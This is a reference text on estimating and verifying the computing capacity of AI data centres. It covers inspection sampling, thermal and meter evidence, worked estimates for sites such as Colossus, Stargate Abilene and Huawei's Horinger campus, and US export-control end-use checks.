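If the host closes one of the four halls, all 75 discrepant racks could be in it, and the inspector would have no chance of finding one however many racks they checked in the other three. If the inspector chooses every 25th rack, the host can work out the pattern after the first few. The inspector should instead number the racks on a plan and choose them with a random number generator that the host can't predict or influence.

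Moving servers between racks is a serious problem because the host would need to fix very few racks. If 5% of the racks are discrepant, a sample of 58 would include about three of them on average. A host that gets the list the night before could fix those three with servers from racks that aren't on it. The same is true of the 270-rack sample, since 1% of 270 is also about three. Servers that slide out easily for repairs are also easy to move between racks.

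The inspector can reduce this risk by choosing each rack just before checking it and recording every serial number, so that the same server can't pass inspection twice. Seals on the racks would help during a long visit. If the operator has several sites, inspectors may need to visit them at the same time, because the operator could move servers between them by lorry.

If a check catches only half of the discrepant racks it is applied to, the inspector needs to check about twice as many racks, or around 117 instead of 58 and 540 instead of 270. This holds only if the misses are random. If the operator has installed convincing empty servers and the inspector looks only at the front panels, the check will miss every one regardless of sample size, so it is much better to open five servers than to look at the fronts of five hundred.

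An inspection can also raise a false alarm, because some racks at an honest site won't match the list. Chips fail, technicians swap servers, and the list may be a week old. If 1% of the racks don't match for reasons like these, an inspector who checks 270 has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Both sides therefore need to agree before the visit on what counts as a discrepancy and how long the operator has to explain it.

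## Telling whether the equipment is running, and for whom

A rack can match the operator's list and still be switched off. Operators often finish a building and its cooling before they have chips to put in it, and the chips may then sit idle for lack of a network, a customer or a job. On 22 August 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 air-cooled chillers at xAI's Colossus 2. These provide about 200 MW of cooling, enough for roughly 110,000 GB200 chips. Some racks were already there, but xAI still had to raise the money for the chips.

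An empty hall is poor evidence that nobody wants the computing, because sometimes customers can't get chips at any price. Goldman Sachs found in July 2026 that customers in China were filling new data-centre space more slowly than expected, partly because domestic and imported chips were both scarce, according to *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

### Finished buildings and moving fans

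A finished building is the weakest sign of operation, since it shows only that the site could be running. Moving fans are a better sign. In a status note of 18 August 2026, Epoch AI judged Building 5 at Huawei's Horinger campus to be operational because its structure was complete and some of its cooling-tower fans showed coloured motion artefacts in satellite images. Many satellites record red, green and blue light a fraction of a second apart, so a turning blade is in a different place in each colour and leaves coloured streaks.

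The spinning fans are decent evidence that part of the cooling system was running when the satellite passed over. They are much weaker evidence that the campus was using the 81,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI credits it with. Engineers test cooling before the servers arrive, often with large electric heaters in place of the servers, and wind can turn a fan that has no power. Motionless fans don't prove that a building is idle, because many fans stop in cool weather.

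A visitor at the fence can learn more than a satellite image shows by counting how many fans are turning, noting the air temperature, and coming back at the same time on another day. If the share of moving fans grows over several months of similar weather, the operator is probably adding servers or working them harder.

### Hot turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Heat is stronger evidence that equipment is running than a turning fan. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025) describes a video of plumes rising well above Colossus 1, xAI's first Memphis site. A plume shows that something is burning fuel, but plumes from neighbouring stacks merge, so it is hard to count machines from them. A thermal camera, which records infrared radiation, can show which individual machines are hot.

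The dispute over the turbines at Colossus 1 was partly about how many were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group opposed to the turbines, counted 35 in ordinary aerial photographs. Its press release, *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*, put their total capacity at 422 MW and treated all of them as in use, which the photographs could not show. The mayor of Memphis, who had been in contact with xAI, said that only 15 were on and that the company was storing the others at the site. The group then took thermal images, which showed 33 turbines giving off significant heat, according to a Guardian article carried by the Taipei Times in April 2025. The mayor may have been right on the day he spoke, but the thermal images are hard to reconcile with his account that 20 of the turbines were in storage.

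xAI didn't answer questions from ProPublica about the number of turbines. In a webinar quoted by Willison (2025), xAI's side argued that temporary turbines could stay for up to 364 days without a permit. The county health department also took the view that they needed none, as The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* reported. The satellite image that showed at least 24 turbines in July 2025, when the department approved a permit for 15, wasn't a thermal image, so it gives no information about how many were running.

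Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom, repeated the exercise at Southaven, the Mississippi site that powers Colossus 2. Gillies explains in *Inside the reporting* that the reporter, Evan Simon, flew a thermal drone from behind a house across the street, with the owner's permission, because height limits at a nearby park would have kept it too low to see over the trees. Three experts helped to interpret the images before Floodlight published a number. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that 15 of the site's 27 turbines were running in late January 2026. Public records showed that xAI had used 18 of them since at least November, so the images were a fair guide to the number in use but missed a few.

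| Site and date | Turbines present | Covered by a permit | Apparently running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis, spring 2025 | 35 | None | 33 |
| Memphis, early July 2025 | At least 24 | 15 | Unknown |
| Southaven, late January 2026 | 27 | None | 15 |

xAI didn't respond to Floodlight either. Mississippi's environment department stood by its exemption for turbines on trailers, and in October 2026 it still maintained that they complied with state rules, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The federal Environmental Protection Agency declined to answer questions about the turbines and referred Floodlight to local authorities.

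Later accounts of the Memphis images add no independent confirmation. A statement in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* puts the number of running turbines at over 30, and Gaffney writes that flyovers found 35 operating. Both figures seem to come from the same flights, and 35 is the number of turbines present, not the number that were hot.

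A hot turbine may also be running well below full output. If all 33 had been of average size and at full output, they would have produced about 400 MW. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the whole of Colossus 1 at about 300 MW five months later, so many of the turbines were probably running at part load. A turbine also stays warm for some time after it stops. At a site that runs on grid power, the turbines can be cold while every chip is busy, so a visitor there would learn more by pointing the camera at the cooling equipment.

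### Water temperature and electricity meters

A visitor with access to the cooling pipes can calculate the servers' heat output from the water's flow rate and temperature rise. Both measurements are needed, because a 5 °C rise at full flow carries as much heat as a 10 °C rise at half flow. This gives the heat output in megawatts, which a thermal image of a turbine can't, but the figure includes heat from idle chips.

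Electricity meter readings are the best of these signs. They measure energy use directly, and operators and utilities usually keep them for every 15 or 30 minutes, so a visitor can see how much electricity was used before the visit. But a utility's meter misses power generated on site, and it would be a very poor guide to Colossus 2, which gets much of its power from turbines in the next state. It may also count electricity used by cooling, offices or a neighbour. A meter between the UPS and the racks avoids most of these problems.

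Even a perfect meter can't show whether computing is useful. An operator who wanted to impress an investor could run test programs on every chip during a visit.

### What a load of 40% can mean

Suppose that a visitor reads 32 MW on the IT meter of the invented building, which has 80 MW of IT power and room for 40,000 chips. The load is 40%. Suppose also that an idle chip and its share of the server draw a quarter of their full power. (The real fraction varies, so it is worth asking the host.) If the building is full, the share of busy chips follows from:

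Load = busy share + 0.25 × idle share

With 20% of the chips busy and 80% idle, this gives 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.40. But 40% has other explanations:

| Explanation | Chips installed | Chips busy during the visit | Load over the rest of the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly filled, all busy | 16,000 | 16,000 | Never above 32 MW |
| Full, mostly idle | 40,000 | 8,000 | Usually near 32 MW, never below 20 MW |
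| Half switched off for maintenance, the rest at 80% load | 40,000 | 14,700 | About 64 MW before and after |
| Full, between large jobs | 40,000 | 8,000 | Close to 80 MW on most days |

The single reading is compatible with anything from 16,000 to 40,000 installed chips. It can also be far from the average load. If the building ran at 72 MW for 26 days of a month and at 32 MW for the four days between two jobs, its average load would be 67 MW, or 83%. A visitor on one of those four days would report less than half the average.

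A month of power readings shows whether low power use is temporary, because of maintenance or gaps between jobs, or lasting. The highest reading also sets a lower limit on the number of chips, since drawing 60 MW for an hour takes at least 30,000 chips at 2 kW each. The lowest reading sets an upper limit on how many chips were switched on at that moment. If the load fell to 12 MW, at most 24,000 chips had power, because even idle chips draw 0.5 kW each.

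A meter reading that stays at 32 MW all month is consistent with either a partly filled building or a full one with mostly idle chips, so someone has to look in the hall to tell which it is. There is some reason to expect a partly filled building, at least where the chips are good. In AsiaOne's *China's push for green power use in AI projects faces hurdles* (2026), Pei Shanpeng, a director at a Chinese power company, says that GPUs are so expensive that operators want to use them as quickly and as intensively as possible.

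### Old, new and ordinary chips on one meter

Estimating computing capacity from power use is harder when different chips share a meter. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported in September 2025 that Colossus 1 had about 200,000 H100 and H200 chips and about 30,000 newer GB200s. Each GB200 has 2.5 times the peak performance of an H100, so the GB200s provided 27% of the site's peak performance while making up 13% of its chips.

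If the site's 300 MW is IT power and each GB200 needs 2.1 kW, about 1.2 kW is left for each older chip. A 60 MW drop in metered power could then mean that the operator switched off either about 29,000 GB200s (71,000 H100-equivalents) or about 50,000 older chips (50,000 H100-equivalents). Idle chips make the drop harder to interpret, because the two types may draw different fractions of their full power when idle.

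Ordinary cloud servers and storage cause a larger error. If they used 12 of the 32 MW in the hypothetical building, only 20 MW would be left for AI, enough for 10,000 busy chips instead of 16,000. A single site-wide reading doesn't show this split. Separate meters for each hall or row of racks do, if the operator keeps AI servers apart from other equipment, and many modern racks measure their own power.

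### Idle data centres in China

In March 2025, Caiwei Chen reported for MIT Technology Review that many newly built AI data centres in China were empty. Her sources included contractors, project managers and an executive at a GPU server company, according to AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025). Her article's most quoted figure, that up to 80% of new computing resources were unused, comes from Chinese news outlets. Her interviews support the claim that a lot of computing was idle but can't establish the percentage.

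Rental prices are consistent with her account. TechSpot's summary of the same report puts the monthly rent of a server with eight H100s at 75,000 yuan, down from about 180,000, and adds that some operators preferred leaving their facilities idle to running them at a loss. Many operators had also built sites for training in remote places with cheap power, which suited customers who needed quick responses from a model poorly.

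Newer evidence is more mixed. *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that a November 2026 commentary in the Communist Party newspaper Study Times put nationwide rack occupancy at 71.4% at the end of June. The commentary said that advanced computing was scarce, while some centres backed by local governments had bought chips too weak for current models. It also said that the leading internet companies run their advanced chips at full load, according to etnet, a Hong Kong financial news service.

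The 71.4% and the 80% can both be true, because rack occupancy measures how many racks contain equipment, whether or not anyone is using it, and a national figure covers ordinary data centres too. The national figure also doesn't show regional differences. Only seven provinces were above 75%, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* (2026), which cites a Chinese government research institute.

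Vacant space can easily coexist with a shortage, because older halls often can't power or cool AI racks and are expensive to convert, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis in the same Korea Times article. A visitor who finds a quiet building should therefore ask how much power each rack can draw and which chips the owner bought, since a quiet hall of 5 kW racks is almost no evidence about AI.

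### Training or serving, and for which customer

A busy chip may be training a model or serving one, which means running it to answer users' requests. In principle, the two have different load patterns. A big training run keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, with sudden drops when it fails or pauses, while user demand tends to rise by day and fall at night. But a company can smooth out that daily cycle by serving users in several time zones or filling quiet hours with other work. Some training also has the model generate large amounts of text, which creates a load much like that of serving.

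Someone who wants to hide a training run can blur the power pattern further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that classifying chips' work from their power use would probably be difficult when a well-resourced state is trying to evade detection. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could identify some jobs, record their power patterns, and compare other jobs against them.

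The network can be more informative than the meter. The same report describes groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group but only a slow connection to the outside, which is enough to send text to users but too slow to exchange the data that a large training run needs. If an inspector could confirm this wiring and monitor it, that would be good evidence that the chips weren't taking part in such a run. Finding fast links everywhere wouldn't show that the chips were being used for training, since chips connected that way can also serve users.

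No physical sign shows which AI model the servers are running. They can run one company's model in the morning and a competitor's in the afternoon with no visible change.

The customer is nearly as hard to identify, and several companies may share a building. According to Gaffney, SpaceX disclosed in May 2026 that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Gaffney puts the total at Colossus 1 at more than 220,000 GPUs. Even if Anthropic had all of those, roughly 100,000 of its chips would have to be at Colossus 2, where SpaceXAI trains its own model, Grok. The hot turbines at Southaven may have been powering either company's work. The contract also doesn't show how many of the 325,000 chips are in use, because a customer can pay for idle capacity.

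The company that owns the building may not own the chips or run work on them. A Huawei sign on the gate is a much better clue to who runs a site than the absence of a ByteDance sign, because Huawei builds nearly all of its own data centres and ByteDance leases almost all of its space. A visitor can ask the host who owns the building, who owns the chips and who runs work on them, but a confidentiality clause will probably cover the last answer. Company filings and former employees are often better sources on who runs the work than anything on the site.

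## Combining the evidence into an estimate for one site

After a visit, an analyst may have a transformer rating, a generator count, a cooling estimate and a glimpse of a few racks through a doorway. These usually lead to different power figures. Averaging them all would be a mistake, because some are upper limits, some are lower limits, and several may be copies of one company figure.

### From clues to a single power figure

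The first step is to convert every clue to IT power, after subtracting spares, and to note what kind of number comes out.

| Clue | Conversion to IT power | What the result is |
|---|---|---|
| Chips counted in the hall | Number × server power per chip × 1.14 | An estimate for the installed stock |
| UPS ratings | None needed | An estimate of capacity |
| Cooling equipment | Divide by the cooling overhead | An estimate of capacity, with wide error |
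| Substation or main turbines | Divide by peak PUE | An upper limit |
| Backup generators | Divide by peak PUE | Usually a lower limit on planned capacity |

Next, the analyst checks that all the figures cover the same buildings on the same date. A substation may supply a whole campus while the chillers serve only one building, and a permit from last year may include an unbuilt hall. The analyst also traces each figure to its origin, to avoid counting copies of the same figure as separate evidence.

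Only then does it make sense to weigh the estimates. Say the chillers at the invented 80 MW building point to 91 MW, give or take a factor of 1.4, and the UPS ratings to 78 MW, give or take a factor of 1.2. Because these errors are factors, one averages the logarithms of the estimates and gives each this weight:

Weight = 1 ÷ (natural logarithm of the error factor)²

The chillers get a weight of 8.8 and the UPS a weight of 30, about 3.4 times as much. The combined estimate is 81 MW, with an error factor of 1.17. The formula requires both figures to estimate the same quantity and to have independent errors. The average excludes limits, so if the substation can support only 70 MW of computing, the analyst has to find out what went wrong instead of settling on a number between 70 and 81 MW.

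### From power to chips and performance

Epoch AI uses three formulas for the rest of the calculation:

- Chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)
- Performance = chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip
- H100-equivalents = performance ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Chip power is the maker's rating for one AI chip alone. The server overhead covers the rest of the AI server, such as CPUs, memory and networking. The IT overhead is the usual factor of 1.14 for IT equipment outside those servers. For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI works out the server overhead from data sheets. For other makers' chips, it uses a combined factor of 1.74 for both overheads, taken from Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 rack. Dividing that by 1.14 gives a server overhead of about 1.53.

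That rack draws 1.83 kW per GPU, so a server overhead of 1.53 implies a chip power of about 1.2 kW. Multiplying this by the combined overhead of 1.74 gives 2.09 kW per chip, so the 80 MW building can power about 38,000 chips. At 5 petaflops per chip, that is roughly 97,000 H100-equivalents. Dividing 80 MW by 1.2 kW, without the overheads, would give 67,000 chips, which is 74% too many. Applying the 1.74 to the power of a whole rack would give too few, because rack power already includes the server overhead.

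### Six estimates for Stargate Abilene

The evidence for Stargate Abilene agrees fairly well. Epoch AI has six sources on the facility power of each building, some of them direct reports of power capacity and others results from its cooling and chip models. Their figures range from 139 to 190 MW, so the highest is 37% above the lowest.

Epoch AI settled on 147 MW, which it considers the most trustworthy and consistent value. The middle of the range is 165 MW, so it evidently gave some sources more weight than others. This may be because the 147 MW came from a stated chip count, which Epoch AI trusts more than cooling evidence. With a peak PUE of 1.4, 147 MW of facility power is 105 MW of IT power, and at 2.1 kW per GB200 chip that is exactly 50,000 chips, a number round enough to suggest a stated count. If the true figure were 190 MW, the same calculation would give about 65,000 chips per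 building.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives about 824 MW of IT power for the whole campus in November 2026, which is consistent with about eight such buildings. Tom's Hardware's article on SemiAnalysis's visit to Inner Mongolia gives about 820 MW for Abilene. It is hard to know how much this agreement strengthens the estimate. SemiAnalysis sells its data-centre model and doesn't publish it, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, so an outsider can't tell whether SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI started from the same company statement.

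### Copies and shared assumptions

Under the weighting formula, six independent estimates, each good to within a factor of 1.4, would combine into one good to within a factor of 1.15. If all six repeat one press release, the combined estimate is still only good to within a factor of 1.4. An analyst who didn't notice the shared source would report the narrower range, and the calculation would not reveal the mistake.

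Partial dependence is more common and harder to spot. Epoch AI mentions a 2024 report by Crusoe, the company developing the Abilene campus, that gave information on both the campus's power capacity and its number of GPUs. An analyst could make one estimate directly from the power capacity and another by applying the chip formula to the GPU count. Comparing the two would help catch arithmetic errors, but both would be wrong if Crusoe was describing a plan that later changed. Two estimates can also share an assumption. For example, if the assumed peak PUE is too low, the IT power calculated from the transformers and from the generators will be too high by the same percentage.

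Epoch AI infers the chips in many buildings from their owners' chip holdings, but it infers xAI's holdings from xAI's data centres. Using those holdings to estimate the chips in an xAI building would be circular, because it would return the original assumption. Epoch AI says it avoids this by relying only on the independent parts of its ownership data.

A company's own figure can be the best evidence available, since the company knows what it installed. It should count as one piece of evidence, however many news sites repeat it. Equipment figures that different people recorded for different purposes are more useful as a check. For example, a chiller's nameplate and an air permit for generators could both be misleading, but probably for different reasons.

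### The power at Huawei's Horinger campus

The evidence from Horinger is more limited. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's estimate for the site. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the North zone, one roof has three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and another has no visible cooling, so the estimate excludes that zone as unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. Four apparently complete buildings in the West and South zones have dense cooling equipment. Epoch AI's cooling model estimates their total IT power at 286 MW.

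Xataka, a Spanish technology site, reports that Epoch AI compared this result with two others: 304 MW from the substation and 230 MW from the backup generators. Xataka doesn't specify whether these are IT or facility power, or which buildings they cover. That matters a good deal:

| Clue | Reported figure | IT power if the figure is already IT power | IT power if it is facility power, at a peak PUE of 1.2 | The same at 1.4 |
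|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 286 MW | 286 MW | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Substation | 304 MW | 304 MW | 253 MW | 217 MW |
| Backup generators | 230 MW | 230 MW | 192 MW | 164 MW |

If Epoch AI had already converted the figures to computing power, they agree about as well as the six at Abilene. They also fall in the expected order, with the substation highest and the generators lowest. If they are facility power, they conflict somewhat, because the cooling model's 286 MW of computing would need 343 to 400 MW of facility power and the substation could supply only 304 MW. Some of the cooling units could then be spares, or the model's estimate could be too high. Its usual error factor of 1.4 gives a range of 204 to 400 MW, so even this reading wouldn't rule out the model's result. The low generator figure matters less, since Huawei may have chosen to back up only part of the load.

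#### Why only 170 MW counts as operating

Epoch AI puts the campus's current IT power at 170 MW, which seems to conflict with all three figures because it includes two deductions. Epoch AI first multiplies the cooling-based capacity of 286 MW by the district's rack occupancy of about 76%, which gives 216 MW. It then subtracts 46 MW for Building 2, which it didn't expect to be operational until December 2026.

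| Building | Operational, by Epoch AI's estimate | IT power after the 76% adjustment | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 | May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5 | August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| Total operating | | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| 2 | December 2026 | 46 MW | 23,000 |
| Total for all four | | 216 MW | 104,000 |

So the 286 MW is the capacity of four buildings, while the 170 MW is the power that the equipment in three of them could draw if their racks are 76% occupied. Comparing the substation directly with 170 MW would suggest a lot of spare power, though most of the gap comes from the two deductions. (Dividing 304 MW by 1.4 happens to give 217 MW, almost the same as the total for all four buildings. That doesn't confirm the 76%, which comes from counts of racks in the district and has nothing to do with the substation.)

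The estimate also depends on the date. In March 2026 only Building 1 was operating, with 42 MW, so an estimate from a chip count that month and one from images taken in August could have differed by a factor of four and both been correct.

### From 170 MW to 81,000 H100-equivalents

Cottier and Bye estimate that the three operating buildings contain about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei documents indicate that the campus has servers designed mainly for training and running large models, which is decent evidence that AI chips of some kind are there. Cottier and Bye derived the mix of types from Epoch AI's estimates of how many chips Huawei sold and when, assuming four months between sale and use.

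With that delay, the chips in Building 5 were sold around April 2026, and those in Building 1 around February 2025. Those dates imply that Building 1 has a mixture of 910Bs and 910Cs, and that the others have only 910Cs. The published figures for the buildings with only 910Cs imply about 1.56 kW of IT power per chip, so Buildings 4 and 5, with 128 MW between them, hold about 82,000 of them. Building 1 has the remaining 23,000, along with the 910Bs.

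The figure of 1.56 kW per chip depends on overheads that Epoch AI took from an Nvidia rack, but data for Huawei's own system give a similar result. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* puts the 384-chip CloudMatrix at 11.4 kW of total power per terabyte of memory. Each chip has 128 gigabytes, so this works out to 1.46 kW per chip, which would allow about 7% more chips on the same power.

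Performance is the easier step. Each 910C is equal to about 0.76 H100s. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks Huawei likely meant the 910C to double the 910B's performance, so a 910B would be about 0.38. That gives:

105,000 × 0.76 + 8,000 × 0.38 ≈ 83,000

Epoch AI's published total is 81,000, and differences in rounding or in the 910B's rating could explain the gap. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* gives the system about 300 petaflops in 16-bit, or 0.79 H100s per chip if 8-bit is twice as fast. The 910C's performance is therefore one of the most reliable numbers in the estimate, although every source for it may be relying on Huawei's specifications.

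#### How much the sales data can support

The sales data show which chips Huawei could have installed, but not which ones it installed. Epoch AI attributes ownership of all Ascend chips to Chinese customers collectively, so there is no separate record for Horinger. Huawei could have kept older chips for its own campus and sold the better ones, or done the reverse.

Cottier and Bye note that the chips in their estimate would be about 11% of the 907,000 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026. Huawei had therefore sold enough chips for the estimate to be plausible, but the sales total can't confirm how many are at one site. The sales total looks reasonable. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* expected 653,000 910Cs in 2025, an average of 163,000 per quarter. For both figures to hold, Huawei would have had to sell up to 254,000 more in the first quarter of 2026, which is possible if production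 was still growing.

The dates are a bigger weakness, particularly for Building 1. It was structurally complete in February 2025, and an image from June shows its fans turning, so it may have opened at any time in between. If it opened in February, its chips would have been sold around October 2024. SemiAnalysis estimates that most of the 507,000 Ascend chips shipped in 2024 were 910Bs, so an error of a few months could almost completely change the estimate of which chips the building contains.

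### Changing the assumptions

The table below shows the estimate for the three operating buildings with one assumption changed at a time. The 910B estimate assumes that the chip uses half the power of a 910C, since it has half the performance. The estimate for the newer Ascend 950DT uses Epoch AI's projection for Building 6, which works out at 1.78 kW and 0.49 H100-equivalents per chip.

| Assumption changed | Ascend chips | H100-equivalents | Change |
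|---|---|---|---|
| None | 113,000 | 81,000 | |
| All racks full | 149,000 | 107,000 | +32% |
| Half the racks full | 74,000 | 53,000 | −34% |
| A fifth of the power goes to ordinary servers | 90,000 | 65,000 | −20% |
| Building 1 has only 910Bs | 136,000 | About 81,000 | Almost none |
| Building 5 has chips like the 950DT | 107,000 | 64,000 | −21% |

Filling Building 1 with 910Bs adds 23,000 chips to the site but hardly any performance, because two of the older chips together match one newer chip in both performance and power use. This holds only if power limits the number of chips. If the building has room for just the 31,000 chips that Epoch AI's estimate implies, and all are 910Bs, the site's computing capacity falls to about 74,000 H100-equivalents. The analyst therefore needs to know whether a hall would run out of power or rack space first.

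The Building 5 case is a stress test. The 950DT probably came too late for a building that opened in August 2026, although production of a related chip, the 950PR, was increasing a few months earlier. The newer chips would reduce the total because each uses slightly more power than a 910C but has only about two thirds of the 910C's peak 8-bit performance.

Occupancy matters most, and there is good reason to doubt that 76% applies to this campus, because it is an average for a district with both ordinary servers and AI chips. Occupancy could be higher here, since Huawei makes its own chips and might fill its own halls first. But Chinese builders can finish data centres faster than Huawei can make chips to put in them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*, so the halls could also be half empty.

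Cottier and Bye give a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents for Horinger. The upper end is nearly four times the lower, which seems about right given how much the occupancy and the cooling model could each change the result. The interval is still narrow enough to show that Horinger is much smaller than xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which they estimate has about 14 times its computing capacity. Even at 141,000, Horinger would have only about an eighth as much. But the interval doesn't establish whether Horinger is the largest AI data centre in China, since they think two other sites could match or slightly exceed it.

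#### An official total that seems too small

The one outside figure to compare with Epoch AI's comes from ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE. It cites official documents that put the AI computing capacity of the entire Horinger New Area, which has 62 data-centre projects at various stages, at 146,000 petaflops. Epoch AI's estimate for the Huawei campus alone is 160,000 petaflops in 8-bit, which is more than the official figure for the whole area.

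The most likely explanation is that the officials count 16-bit operations. Huawei's campus would then have 80,000 petaflops, or 55% of the official total. Alternatively, the documents may predate Building 5. Without that building, Epoch AI's estimate would be about 81,000 petaflops at 8-bit precision, or 56% of the official total.

The VNET campus in Ulanqab shows the same conflict. Two conflicts in the same direction make a difference in number format a more likely explanation, but they would also appear if Epoch AI's method overestimated Chinese sites in general. Asking the officials which format they use would help, and would not require access to any building.

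### What a visit to Horinger would add

If a visitor could see only one thing, it should probably be the server halls. Reading a label would show which type of chip is in that rack, and walking the rows would replace the district's 76% figure with an actual count. The most useful thing to learn about power would be which buildings the substation supplies. With full racks, Building 6 alone would need about 178 MW of IT power, so new transformers would suggest that Huawei is preparing to open it.

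Utilisation is the least certain part of the estimate. ABC Color cites an estimate by the internet company Tencent that GPUs in Chinese computing centres are, on average, less than 30% utilised. In the same article, the head of a smaller computing company in Horinger says it matches its capacity to signed orders plus 10%. Neither figure is strong evidence of how heavily the chips in Huawei's halls are used.

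Even with full access, inspectors couldn't rely on the chip maker's records to check serial numbers here, because Huawei is both the maker and the operator. They would need another source, such as shipping documents or a supplier's records.

The table is this reference's own assessment, not Epoch AI's. The percentages are rough judgements and assume an honest host.

| Access | Power | Chip type | Number of chips | Use |
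|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote evidence only | 286 MW for four buildings, usually within a factor of 1.4 | Inferred from national sales | About 113,000 in three buildings, if 76% of racks are occupied | Moving fans on a few dates |
| Public road | Small gain: cables may show which zones the substation supplies | No gain | No gain | Plumes and moving fans on the day |
| Drone or aircraft, if permitted | Small gain over good satellite images | No gain | No gain | With a thermal camera, a rough share of cooling in operation |
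| Guided tour | Within about 20%, if the host shows nameplates and identifies spares | The host's word, or a label in a demonstration hall | The host's figure for occupancy | Perhaps one reading in the control room |
| Walk through the server halls | Small further gain | Settled for racks with readable labels | Within about 5% for halls seen; still inferred for the rest | Which servers appear to be switched on |
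| Full access with records and instruments | Within a few per cent | Settled for the servers checked, with records from outside Huawei as a safeguard | Within a few per cent, if no building is closed | Load over past months; customers and types of work only if the records are complete |

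## Inspections with a right of access: export controls and proposed treaties

A company can turn away a researcher without penalty, but if it turns away an inspector it may lose its supply of chips, and under a treaty its government could be accused of cheating. American export-control officials already carry out inspections backed by the threat of cutting off chips, and researchers have proposed far more thorough ones to enforce an international agreement on AI.

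### How an end-use check works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, including advanced AI chips. Its officials monitor foreign buyers through end-use checks. They check whether a buyer is genuine before the goods leave (a pre-licence check), and afterwards whether the goods are on site and being used as agreed (a post-shipment verification).

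The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), published in May, describes the procedure:

1. A specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments and picks some to check.
2. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both. The official who will make the visit arranges it through the US embassy and the foreign government.
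3. The official visits the site, looks for the goods and collects evidence.
4. The specialist records the result and recommends a rating, which a supervisor approves or changes.
5. After a bad result, the specialist puts the company on a watch list and, if there are signs of a violation, opens an investigative lead.

Most of the visitors are export control officers, whom BIS posts to American embassies and consulates. Pairs of special agents based in the United States cover countries outside the officers' areas.

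The officials depend on cooperation from the company and, in practice, from its government. If a company restricts access or doesn't answer, the officials rate the check "unverified". BIS can then put the company on a public Unverified List, which makes its later purchases harder. This matters a lot to a company that wants more American chips, but very little once it has what it needs. Arranging visits in advance also gives a dishonest host time to prepare.

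The auditors examined the ratings of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus from fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Officials rated 544 favourable and 38 unfavourable, meaning they saw signs of a violation. The other 94 were rated unverified because officials failed to complete them. Some of these incomplete checks were still informative. For example, one company didn't respond and had no premises in Hong Kong, where its goods had supposedly gone.

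BIS argues that bad results in nearly 20% of its checks show that the checks work. The checks clearly do find problems, but the 20% can't be used to estimate how many buyers break the rules, because the specialists were looking for risky shipments. They also selected shipments differently, with one looking at the past 12 months and another going back as far as five years.

### How much the officers can cover

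The number of officials abroad has grown quickly from a low base. In June 2025 there were 12 export control officers overseas, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). A year later, the head of BIS told a House committee that there were 25 enforcement officials and asked for enough money to have 65 (Kessler, 2026, in *FY27 BIS Budget*).

| Period | Officials stationed abroad | End-use checks |
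|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years 2022 and 2023 | 11 officers and one analyst | 2,988 in two years |
| Fiscal year 2025 | 12 officers in June 2025 | 1,840 |
| July 2026 | 25 | Year not finished |
| Request for fiscal year 2027 | 65 | |

The 1,840 checks took place in 73 countries, and officers stationed abroad made about 88% of them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. That is about 1,620 checks, or 135 for each of 12 officers, which leaves less than two working days per check, including travel and paperwork. At a site like xAI's Colossus 1, reading the serial number of every server in a sample of 58 racks would take about eight hours, roughly half the time available. Reading the serial numbers of all 3,712 chips in those racks, at a minute each, would take about 62 hours, as long as four ordinary checks. If 65 officers shared the same number of checks,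 each would have about two weeks per check.

Coverage is also uneven. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge*, an appeal for a larger BIS budget, describes one officer covering Australia and all of South-East Asia, a region it calls central to AI chip smuggling. BIS now has more people abroad, so one officer may no longer cover that whole area.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) counts 642 post-shipment verifications for mainland China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, against 9.3 million exports, or one verification for every 14,600 exports.

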